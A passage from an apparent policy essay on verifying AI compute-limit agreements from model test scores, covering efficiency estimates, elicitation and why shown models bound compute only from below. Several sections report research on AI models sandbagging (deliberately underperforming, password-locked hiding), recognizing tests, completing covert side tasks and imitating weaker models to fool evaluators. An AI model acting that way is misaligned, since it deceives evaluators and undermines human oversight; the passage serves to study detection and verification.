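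Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, used such models in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The harmless models could behave oddly, for example by switching languages, but could not score more than 5 points below the models they came from. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

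In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Transcripts and prompts helped little because the sandbaggers answered much like a weaker model. The probes did better, correctly flagging one sandbagger, but the harmless models' odd behavior also triggered them.

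In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen worked examples. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The team caught the sandbagger it had missed earlier, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

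This ambiguity matters less to a verifier who wants to estimate compute, because the estimate depends on the best score the model can reach. A harmless model that improves after one example has also reached a higher score. Whether the first score was low on purpose matters for trust between the parties, but not for the estimate.

However, the example had to come from a test on which the models were sandbagging. Neither training them on other tasks nor training them to refuse less restored their performance on that test. A verifier would therefore need to guess which ability a model was hiding and have at least one correct solution to train the model on. This may be difficult if the verifier's own experts and models lack that ability.

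Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. They tested ten models, including five from a practice game, and used only tests with clear right answers. Their results provide little evidence about long, open-ended work, such as a research project.

Niyigaba and colleagues tried to recover performance by working on the model's internals, which requires the weights. They had four openly available models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, answer the same 400 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Each model answered the questions once with instructions to answer correctly and once with instructions that gave it an incentive to answer wrongly. They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another,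 and linked the heads whose outputs varied together most strongly.

The researchers then sorted the heads into groups. Under the sandbagging instructions, the heads had fewer links within their own groups in all four models and with each of four sorting methods. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, but rewording the honest instructions changed the figure by at most 0.24 points.

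Next, the researchers switched off the small share of heads that had lost the most links. In all sixteen cases, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average. The amount recovered varied between models. Accuracy under the honest instructions fell by at most 1.25 points.

It is not obvious how a verifier would use this method. Niyigaba and colleagues chose the heads by comparing an honest run with a sandbagging run of the same model, and they could produce both because they wrote the instructions. A verifier testing a foreign model would first have to find a condition under which it answered honestly, and could then simply run the test under that condition. The method would help if heads found on one subject could also be used to recover hidden ability on another, for which the verifier had no honest run.

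Nobody outside such experiments has a password or a known true score. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehavior because it has to be measured against a capability that may be unknown. The paper's method is to fine-tune a model on invented documents that make the stakes of a test more believable, then give the model a reason to score low. In one scenario, the model is told that it has already answered ten questions correctly on a dangerous-capability test, and that more than ten correct answers would lead to training that removes the capability. A test like this can show whether a model is willing to underperform, but not how well it could have done.

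### Models that recognize tests

To hold back only on tests, a model must be able to tell them apart from ordinary use, and recent models often do. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit of 2,300 sessions with that model, a predecessor of Mythos 5. In about 29% of the transcripts, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic also found signs of this awareness inside the model that did not appear in its written reasoning, so a tester who reads only the text would undercount it.

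In June 2026 Anthropic called the rates for Mythos 5 significant. It also found that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training and was lower in deployment. If that holds for other models, a model's behavior on a test it recognizes is an imperfect guide to its behavior in deployment.

A model that notices it is being tested won't necessarily score lower, and it might even try harder if it expects to be graded. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging. But Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested when it comes to controlling what appears in its reasoning and completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the failure to find sandbagging slightly less reassuring.

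A verifier with an ordinary public account can disguise a test as everyday work, because its requests arrive in the same way as a customer's. A formal inspection under an agreement may be much easier for a model to recognize. A tester who has the weights can try to suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

### Strength in another model

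A verifier with the weights of a state's best public model can get a good estimate of the best that model can do by removing its filters, allowing it as much computing time as it can use and training away any sandbagging. If the model were Fable 5.2, the result would be roughly the performance of Mythos 5.2. The verifier would still not have measured Anthropic's internal model from November, which scored 6.9 AECI points higher. Similarly, no amount of work on the released Llama 4 models would have turned them into Behemoth.

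Elicitation can recover strength hidden in the model under test, but it cannot reveal a different model that the state keeps elsewhere. It therefore does not solve the problem that Scher and Thiergart raise, in which a state hands over the wrong model.

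## What a shown model proves about the least compute used

A verifier who cannot find a state's hidden models can still work out the least compute that the visible one must have taken, and compare it with the limit in the agreement. This lower bound depends on three premises:

1. The performance is real, so the model can do what its test scores indicate.
2. The state trained the model itself and did not take the capability from someone else's model.
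3. The developer's algorithmic efficiency was no higher than some stated value, A_max.

If K is the capability that testers observed, the training compute C satisfies

C ≥ f⁻¹(K) / A_max

This inequality still holds when a state withholds its best model. Suppose a verifier calculates that the shown model took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a hidden model took 2 × 10²⁶. The verifier is still right that the state has carried out a run of at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the bound is much looser than if the state had shown its best model. Weakening the released model or failing to get the best out of it in testing also lowers K and therefore the bound. A bound that is too low can make a verifier miss a breach, but won't lead it to accuse a state that complied.

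A false premise is more serious, because it can put the bound above the compute the state actually used. The verifier might then accuse a compliant state. If that state proved its innocence from its records, the other parties would have less reason to believe the next accusation.

### Real performance and independent training

A state that wants to look strong could stage a demonstration. Its developers could show visitors a model solving problems whose answers they had given it in advance, or let it try one problem a thousand times and show only the one success. A verifier with an ordinary account can rule out most such tricks by writing thousands of new questions and sending them to the model. A film of a demonstration, or a table of scores on the developer's website, is much weaker evidence for the first premise.

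Tuning to tests is harder to exclude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Its formula predicts a model's score from the model's capability, the test's difficulty, and how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. The predictions were good for most tests with plenty of data. But on GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower.

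Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different skills. The skills are real, but a verifier who tested only programming would have overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall ability and so overestimated its compute. Testing many unrelated skills reduces this error because tuning a model to all of them takes more resources than tuning it to one.

The second premise fails if the state stole a model's weights, downloaded published ones, or trained its own model on the outputs of someone else's. In each case, the verifier would credit the state with compute that someone else used. DistilBERT, trained with 3% of BERT's compute, shows how large the error can be. The premise is safest for a model that was clearly the strongest in the world when it appeared, because the state had no public model of that strength to learn from, although it could have stolen a stronger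 model that a rival was withholding. If a state's best model is a few months behind published models from other countries, the verifier has little basis for the premise without evidence about how the developer trained the model.

### How much efficiency varies

The verifier needs a value for A_max to use the third premise. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides some of the best public evidence on how widely efficiency varies. It analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. It calculates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

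The researchers converted each score into *log-odds*. For a score y, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 60% has about 0.41, and a score of 40% has about −0.41. Percentages flatten out as they approach 100, while log-odds can keep rising, so a straight line fits them better. The fitted equation is

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

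Ten times as much compute therefore raises the log-odds by 0.79. The period term covers progress that all developers share. The developer term covers what one company does better than others with the same compute, and the model term covers everything left over. Each of these terms converts into a multiplier on compute, and the multipliers together make up A.

Differences in compute efficiency are large. Progress shared across developers made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which began in late 2022, and the last, which ended in early 2025. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. Even among models from the same developer, efficiency differed 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles after adjusting for release period.

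This last figure is the most difficult for a verifier because uncertainty remains even when the verifier knows who trained a model and when. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the differences come from experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning. Errors in the compute figures would also be included in the model term, so the true spread in efficiency may be smaller than 41-fold. But a verifier would have to work with similarly imperfect figures. On MATH Level 5, a test of difficult mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold. The researchers think some developers may have targeted mathematics. If so, tuning to a test weakens both the first and third premises.

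Compute mattered more among the strongest models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to it. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in their first. A 41-fold difference in efficiency is small by comparison, so it is unlikely that a state could have reached the 2025 frontier with a thousandth of the usual compute. This evidence is much less useful for settling whether a training run used half or twice the permitted compute.

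Weak models prove even less about the compute used. The compute of the smallest model able to score 15% (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

### A worked example

Suppose the verifier knows that one model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scores 40% on a test. The same developer releases a second model in the same period that scores 60%. Suppose also that the test has the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro.

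The log-odds rise from −0.405 to 0.405, a difference of 0.811. Dividing by 0.79 gives 1.03 powers of ten, or a factor of about 10.6. The central estimate for the second model is therefore about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The verifier must then allow for the 41-fold spread. If the spread is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, each end lies a factor of √41, or about 6.4, from the center. The estimate becomes a range from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the verifier uses the low end as the lower bound.

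Suppose the agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The central estimate is twice the limit, but the low end is only a third of the limit, so the verifier cannot show a breach to this standard. The low end would reach the limit if the model scored about 69%, which would raise the central estimate to about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Score of the new model | Central estimate (FLOP) | Low end (FLOP) | Compared with a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ |
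|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | Both figures are below it |
| 60% | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | Only the central estimate is above it |
| 69% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Both figures are above it |

The first row could be a weakened release of the same model. If the state releases a version that scores 50% instead of 60%, the central estimate falls by a factor of 3.3 and the apparent breach disappears. Testers could miss a gap of ten percentage points. In the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, they at first missed a model that was underperforming by at least that much.

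Even a score of 69% would leave a fair chance of a false accusation. The low end corresponds to the 90th percentile of efficiency, so about one model in ten is more efficient than that. If a verifier tested twenty models that states had trained at the limit, it should expect about two to look like breaches. It would also tend to investigate the most impressive models first, and among models trained with equal compute, those are the most efficient. If efficiency follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, reducing false alarms to one in a hundred would require a factor of about 29 instead of 6.4, and the new model would have to score about 79%.

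The calculation also treats the known model as typical of its developer. If the known model's efficiency is as uncertain as the new model's, the factor of 6.4 grows to about 14 and the low end drops to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A verifier that knows the compute of many models from the same developer can avoid most of this extra uncertainty by averaging over them, but it may not know the compute of any model from a secretive state.

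The verifier should also choose tests on which both models score somewhere in the middle. In this equation, an increase from 98% to 99% corresponds to almost eight times as much compute, but a few mistakes in the answer key could produce it. Ho and colleagues note that such mistakes can stop scores from reaching 100%.

### Efficiency keeps rising

If the known model is older than the new one, part of the improvement comes from methods developers discovered in between. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain, or about 3.5-fold a year counting from the middle of their first period to the middle of their last. The two estimates may differ partly because of how Mertens and colleagues separate shared progress from the advantages of individual companies.

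The faster rate is the cautious choice for a lower bound because it gives a lower estimate. At sixfold a year, six months of progress lowers the estimate by a factor of 2.4. If the known model in the example were six months older than the new one, the central estimate would fall from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to about 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the limit.

Both rates may be out of date. Cotra and Denain reported that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's range as four to ten times. Loss can fall because a developer uses more compute or uses it better, so the faster fall does not directly measure A. But a verifier who set A_max from data ending in March 2025 could easily have set it too low for a model released at the end of 2026.

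There is direct evidence that outsiders have underestimated efficiency. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

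Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he lowered his guess from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. If an agreement had limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, a verifier who relied on the earlier guess would have accused Anthropic of using three times the limit, even though the models probably complied.

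Part of Nesov's correction concerns number formats. He had assumed that Anthropic trained in an 8-bit format, but now thinks 16-bit training is more likely. Older chips can perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the same chips running for the same time can produce quite different FLOP counts. An agreement would have to specify how to count operations in each format, and a verifier usually can't tell from a model's answers which format its developer used.

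Nesov also points out that McCandlish's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods available later in 2026 make compute about three times as effective. If so, a developer with the newer methods could match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, and a verifier who knew only the older methods would estimate about three times the compute actually used.

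Kaplan appears to disagree with Mertens and colleagues about what drives progress. Kaplan attributes the low compute figures to rapid algorithmic progress, and in Radar Digital's account he argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of capability. Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the advance at the frontier to compute. The dates explain some of the disagreement, since the Mertens data end in March 2025 and Kaplan's compute figures are for Claude models released in 2026. The Mertens result also depends on accurate compute figures for the top models, which companies often do not disclose. If outsiders overestimated those figures too, some of the gains that the regression attributes to compute came from efficiency.

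Some methods work much better in large training runs, so measuring efficiency in small experiments would not be enough. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A new model design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier who tested the design only at the smaller scale would set A_max too low and the compute estimate too high. Mertens and colleagues found a hint that developers of smaller models get more from their compute, which is the opposite pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

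A state can also keep its methods secret, which damages the argument more than keeping a model secret because it can make the bound false rather than just looser. A verifier with access to leading developers could start from the best efficiency they have achieved and add a margin for discoveries it does not know about, but this would loosen the bound. In the worked example, allowing for a threefold secret advantage would lower the low end from 1.7 × 10²⁵ to about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

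backslashN sees the low compute figures as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that verifiers could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Publication would at least help with the third premise, because the verifier would know the methods as well as the developers do. It would also raise the efficiency of anyone training in secret, and so reduce the compute that a given score proves.

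### Computing time instead of training

A developer can also raise a score by letting the model compute longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that reasoning training, which teaches models to use this extra time, turns compute into capability at a different rate from other kinds of training.

The equation from Mertens and colleagues has no term for computing time per answer. Their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, and the top model in their last period, GPT-4.5, does not reason at length before answering. Their slope is therefore a poor guide to reasoning models, which dominate the frontier in December 2026.

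Applying the MMLU-Pro slope to the GPQA Diamond scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o (48%) and o1 (77%) would imply that o1 took about 43 times as much training compute as GPT-4o. The true ratio is probably far smaller if, as Epoch AI believes, o1 is GPT-4o with extra training.

A verifier can reduce this error by testing at the lowest effort setting the developer offers. A score that depends little on extra computing time during the test is better evidence about training, even though elicitation usually aims for the highest score. Some of the effect of reinforcement learning would remain. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but a verifier would need separate data to know how much each additional point requires.

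### From one run to a whole program

A lower bound on one training run is also a lower bound on program compute, since the program includes the run. To get a higher figure, the verifier needs to know what share of the program's compute went into that run. If the share is s, then

program compute = C / s

In the worked example, the low estimate for the run was 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the run took a quarter of all the compute, the program used at least 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But a lower bound has to assume the largest plausible value of s, the run's share of the total. A program that copied published methods, ran few experiments and served no customers might have put nearly all its compute into one run, which would make s close to 1 and the lower bound for the program barely higher than the one for the run.

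Developers have begun to publish information about how they divide their compute. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures for developers to report, one of which is compute allocation. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's explanation that it included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process."

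EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research led by AI took about 12%. These figures divide compute by purpose. A small experiment and a final training run can serve the same purpose, so neither figure gives a value for s. A single week would also be a poor basis for estimating s, because the share depends on whether a large run is under way.

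Spending gives a rough idea of the difference in scale. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

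Experiments and failed runs used only part of the other 98.6%, since Anthropic also serves a very large number of customers and trains several models a year. Still, a verifier who proved that Anthropic had carried out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have accounted for only a very small part of the company's computing power.

The compute that developers need for experiments is no more predictable. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek adopted. Among innovations that took significant resources, the requirement doubled each year. But about half of the innovations needed only a few chips, so a verifier cannot assume that a program with good methods ran large experiments to find them. The program's researchers could also have read about those methods.

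A verifier may want to express the result in chips, which inspectors can count. At the speed assumed above, 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 5,500 H100s for 90 days, while the central estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would occupy about 35,000. The smaller count is close to the 5,000-chip cluster that Scher and Thiergart consider too small to stand out on a national grid. A state could have used half as many chips for twice as long, so the bound on compute sets no firm minimum on the number of chips. The developer could also have rented chips abroad, in which case inspectors might find no suitable data center in the state's territory.

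## Why shown models set no maximum on compute

To prove that a state complied with a compute cap, a verifier needs an upper bound on the compute the state used. A mediocre best known model doesn't provide one, because the state could have carried out a large training run and then withheld the resulting model or shown only a weakened version.

A shown model sets no maximum on a state's compute, even when an estimate based on its score falls under an agreed limit. Suppose again that an agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a developer's earlier model took 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 40%. The best model the state is known to have comes from the same developer and scores 35%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, the central estimate of its training compute is 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To get a maximum, the verifier has to assume that the developer used its compute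 badly, and so multiplies the estimate by 6.4 instead of dividing. The result is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still under the limit.

The verifier can be fairly confident that the state trained this model within the cap. To conclude that the state has done no larger run, it needs four premises:

1. The best model the state has shown scores 35%.
2. A model with that score took at most 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
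3. If the state had a stronger model, it would have shown it.
4. A larger training run would have produced a stronger model.

Testing supports only the first two. The other two are easy to assume without noticing, and both can be false.

### The best model in a sample the owner chose

Suppose a state has twenty models and trained one of them in breach of the cap. If inspectors could pick ten models at random, they would have an even chance of picking the illegal one. A clean result would be evidence of compliance, and a larger sample would make that evidence stronger. If the state picks, it can show the nineteen legal models and withhold the illegal one, and the inspectors will find nothing wrong however carefully they test.

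The best model a state shows is at most as good as the best model it has. Shown capability is therefore a minimum for true capability, and showing another model can only raise that minimum or leave it unchanged. Shown capability is also a maximum only if the state shows its best model.

A low test score can mislead a verifier because the tested model may be able to do more than it did, or because the state may have a better model elsewhere. Most research on the limits of testing deals with the first problem.

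### What a tested model might still be able to do

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain why tests cannot establish an upper limit on even one model's abilities. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or further training, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best method.

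One example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In the first tests, it exploited 5% of buffer overflows, which are programming errors that let an attacker write data into memory where it does not belong. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and acts on the results. With no additional training compute, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several attempts.

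A model can also learn from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might narrowly fail at every skill a dangerous task requires, yet learn enough during the task to complete it. Fine-tuning does not help with abilities that exceed those of human experts, because nobody has correct examples to train on.

Tests that fail to bring out a model's full performance distort a compute estimate less than they distort a safety assessment. The verifier estimates the relation between scores and compute using models whose compute it knows. If poor scaffolding lowers those models' scores as much as the foreign model's, the errors largely cancel. The estimate will be too low if testers can get more out of familiar models than the foreign one, or if the foreign developer has built its model to underperform.

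In the more recent *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) attributes part of the problem to the evaluator. Mahran says it is well known that tests set only a lower bound on capability, and derives a version of this from a simple description of agents, both human and AI, that records only which inputs an agent can tell apart.

Suppose a model can distinguish all the inputs that its evaluator can, and some that the evaluator cannot. If it can identify which inputs the evaluator cannot distinguish, it can answer as if it could not distinguish them either, and its answers will not reveal the finer distinctions. If instead the model cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to answer both in the same way, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. A model can therefore appear less discerning than it is, but it cannot appear more discerning to an evaluator who tests thoroughly.

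For example, an evaluator may be unable to tell a correct proof in some advanced field from one with a subtle error. A model that can detect the error could accept both proofs, and the evaluator would have no reason to suspect that the model can tell them apart.

Mahran concludes that no test of behavior can expose a model that imitates a weaker one exactly. Neither pressing the model harder nor using a better evaluator helps against such an imitation. A sharper evaluator can help against an imperfect imitation, and several evaluators who notice different things may together be sharper than any one of them. A single evaluator sharp enough to test a frontier model may not exist.

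These results concern what a model could do, and they don't show that any real model imitates a weaker one perfectly. They also concern the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but may not be sufficient. The theory treats a fine-tuned model as a different agent from the original, so it is compatible with Taylor and colleagues' success with fine-tuning.

Testers can also run out of hard tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without writing new tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. This problem affects the strongest models most, so it matters less for a state trying to look mediocre.

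One response is to set fewer and longer tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that when testers run only a few tasks, a person can step in if the model runs into a refusal or a CAPTCHA unrelated to the ability being tested. That is impractical across hundreds of tasks. The paper describes the aim as finding the "upper bound" of what AI agents can achieve. This upper bound is the best performance that testers manage to draw out, so it is still a minimum for a verifier.

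Scher thinks agreements that restrict which models may run on monitored chips would be better off listing approved models than banned ones, because it is hard to rule out that a given model could do forbidden research.

Even with a certified maximum for the tested model, the verifier would still have to judge how likely the state is to have a better model.

### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a verifier should change its mind after looking for signs of a secret program and finding none. Let p be the probability of a secret program before the search, and h the probability that a state with such a program would manage to hide its model. If a compliant state never shows anything suspicious, then

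P(secret program, given silence) = p × h / (p × h + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. Of 1,000 states like this one, 100 have a secret program and 900 do not. If violators successfully hide their models 90% of the time, 90 of the 100 stay silent, as do all 900 compliant states. Of these 990 silent states, 90 have a program, so silence lowers the probability of a program only from 10% to 9.1%. If violators succeed just 20% of the time, 20 of 920 silent states have a program, and the probability falls to 2.2%.

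| Probability before the search | Violators hide 100% of the time | 90% | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 27.8% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The value of h cannot be determined from test scores, because it depends on what a state would gain by showing its strength and on whether a secret program would be discovered in some other way.

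The calculation also assumes that compliant states never arouse suspicion. If they set off a false alarm 10% of the time, they would raise no alarm in the other 90%, as often as violators who hide well. The absence of an alarm would then not be evidence of compliance, and the probability would stay at 10%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior from a model. On a fixed testing budget, one result can change a belief only by a limited factor, which depends on how much more likely that result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe, or the reverse.

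A model that misbehaves in one trial out of ten will almost never get through 100 trials without an incident, so a clean record is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 trials will get through 100 of them without an incident about 99% of the time, so a clean record is very weak evidence against rare misbehavior. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

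Further trials help in that setting because each one gives the model another chance to misbehave, but repeatedly questioning a public model doesn't help a verifier learn about a hidden one. If the state would release the same public model with or without a secret program, each answer is equally likely in both cases, so even a million answers would leave the probability at 10%.

Years without exposure may be more informative if a secret program faces a new risk of discovery each year. If a violator has a 90% chance of staying hidden each year, independently of earlier years, the probability that a state has a secret program falls from 10% to 6.2% after five years without exposure and to 3.7% after ten. But some states are better at secrecy than others. If nine violators in ten are never exposed and the tenth is exposed in its first year, the probability falls to 9.1% after one year without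 exposure and is still 9.1% after ten.

Even a low probability of a secret program does not set a maximum on compute. Suppose the verifier wants to be 95% sure that the state has not exceeded some figure, and ignore for simplicity any doubt about the shown model's own compute. If the chance of a secret program is 2.2%, the verifier can use the shown model's figure, but if the chance is 9.1%, the 95% limit has to allow for some of the hidden programs the state might have. The possible size of those programs depends on the state's chips and intentions, and can't be worked out from a public model's scores.

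### Assuming a maximum delay

One way to repair the argument is to make its premise about showing models less demanding. The verifier no longer assumes that the state shows its best model immediately, only that it shows every model within some maximum delay. If the newest shown model took C FLOP, the delay is d years, and the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, then

largest hidden run = C × gᵈ

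The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The table shows how much compute the state could have used for a hidden model, as a multiple of the shown model's compute.

| Maximum delay | Growth of 4× a year | 5× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
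| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 18 months | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 years | 16 | 25 | 36 |

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a rate within Epoch AI's interval, a state that delays showing its models by six months could have a hidden model trained with 2.1 times the shown model's compute. With a two-year delay, the hidden model could have used 20 times as much.

The method can give a useful answer when the delay is short. Suppose the shown model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the limit is again 5 × 10²⁵. At fivefold annual growth, a six-month delay allows a hidden run of 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just within the limit. A two-year delay allows 5 × 10²⁶, ten times the limit. If one treats Anthropic's lead of two to five months over its own public models as a delay, it allows a hidden run only 1.3 to 2.0 times as large as the shown model's.

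But the growth rate describes the largest training runs across the industry and does not limit what one program can do. Epoch AI attributes the growth to developers using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. A state that already has the chips can do the first two without keeping to the industry's pace.

The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the site could do a training run of about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is about nine times as large as the largest known training run, Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. At fivefold growth a year, a ninefold increase would take about seventeen months, but the owner of such a site could make it in a single run.

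Individual developers may not follow a smooth curve either. In a comment on backslashN's post, Nesov guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times his guess for Fable 5.

An agreement would also make the historical rate a poor guide. Compliant states' training runs would stop growing once they reached the agreed cap. A verifier would then have to apply a rate measured during open commercial competition to a secret program that breaks the rules.

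More seriously, nothing limits how long a state can delay release. A government laboratory, which has no customers to lose, can use a model for years without releasing it. An agreement could set a deadline for release, but a state prepared to break the compute cap would probably ignore the deadline too, and the verifier could check compliance only by knowing which models the state had trained. Without a limit on d, the formula gives no limit on the hidden run.

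### Large training runs that produce weak models

Even if the verifier knew about every model the state has and exactly what each can do, it could not put a maximum on the state's compute, because a large training run does not always produce a strong model.

A large training run can produce an unimpressive model if the developer chooses poor data, relies on a design that worked in small experiments but fails in a large one, or uses outdated methods. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, many of them far less. A verifier who judged Grok 4 by the efficiency of those later models would have put its training compute at less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. Grok 4 was not a failure, but a state using an earlier year's methods could have used just as much compute for a model that no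 longer looked impressive.

Good pretraining does not guarantee a strong finished model either. A verifier with only the AECI scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 would probably rank the two models' pretraining in the wrong order.

A run that fails completely may leave no usable model. If a state spends 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then abandons the training because the model has stopped improving, a complete list of its working models will not include the result. Under a rule that counts operations, the state has still broken the cap. The breach matters even though the cap is meant to prevent dangerous models and this run did not produce one, because the state still has the chips and has learned what went wrong, so its next attempt may succeed.

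The maximum for a whole program is even less certain, because a model's capability doesn't rule out any share of the program's compute, however small, as the share that went into its best model. A program whose best model took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have used 2 × 10²⁷ in all if 99% went into experiments, failed runs, other models and answering users' questions. The number of chips and the time they run do limit this total, so a verifier who wants a maximum would do better to count chips than to test models.

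## When states reveal strength and when they hide it

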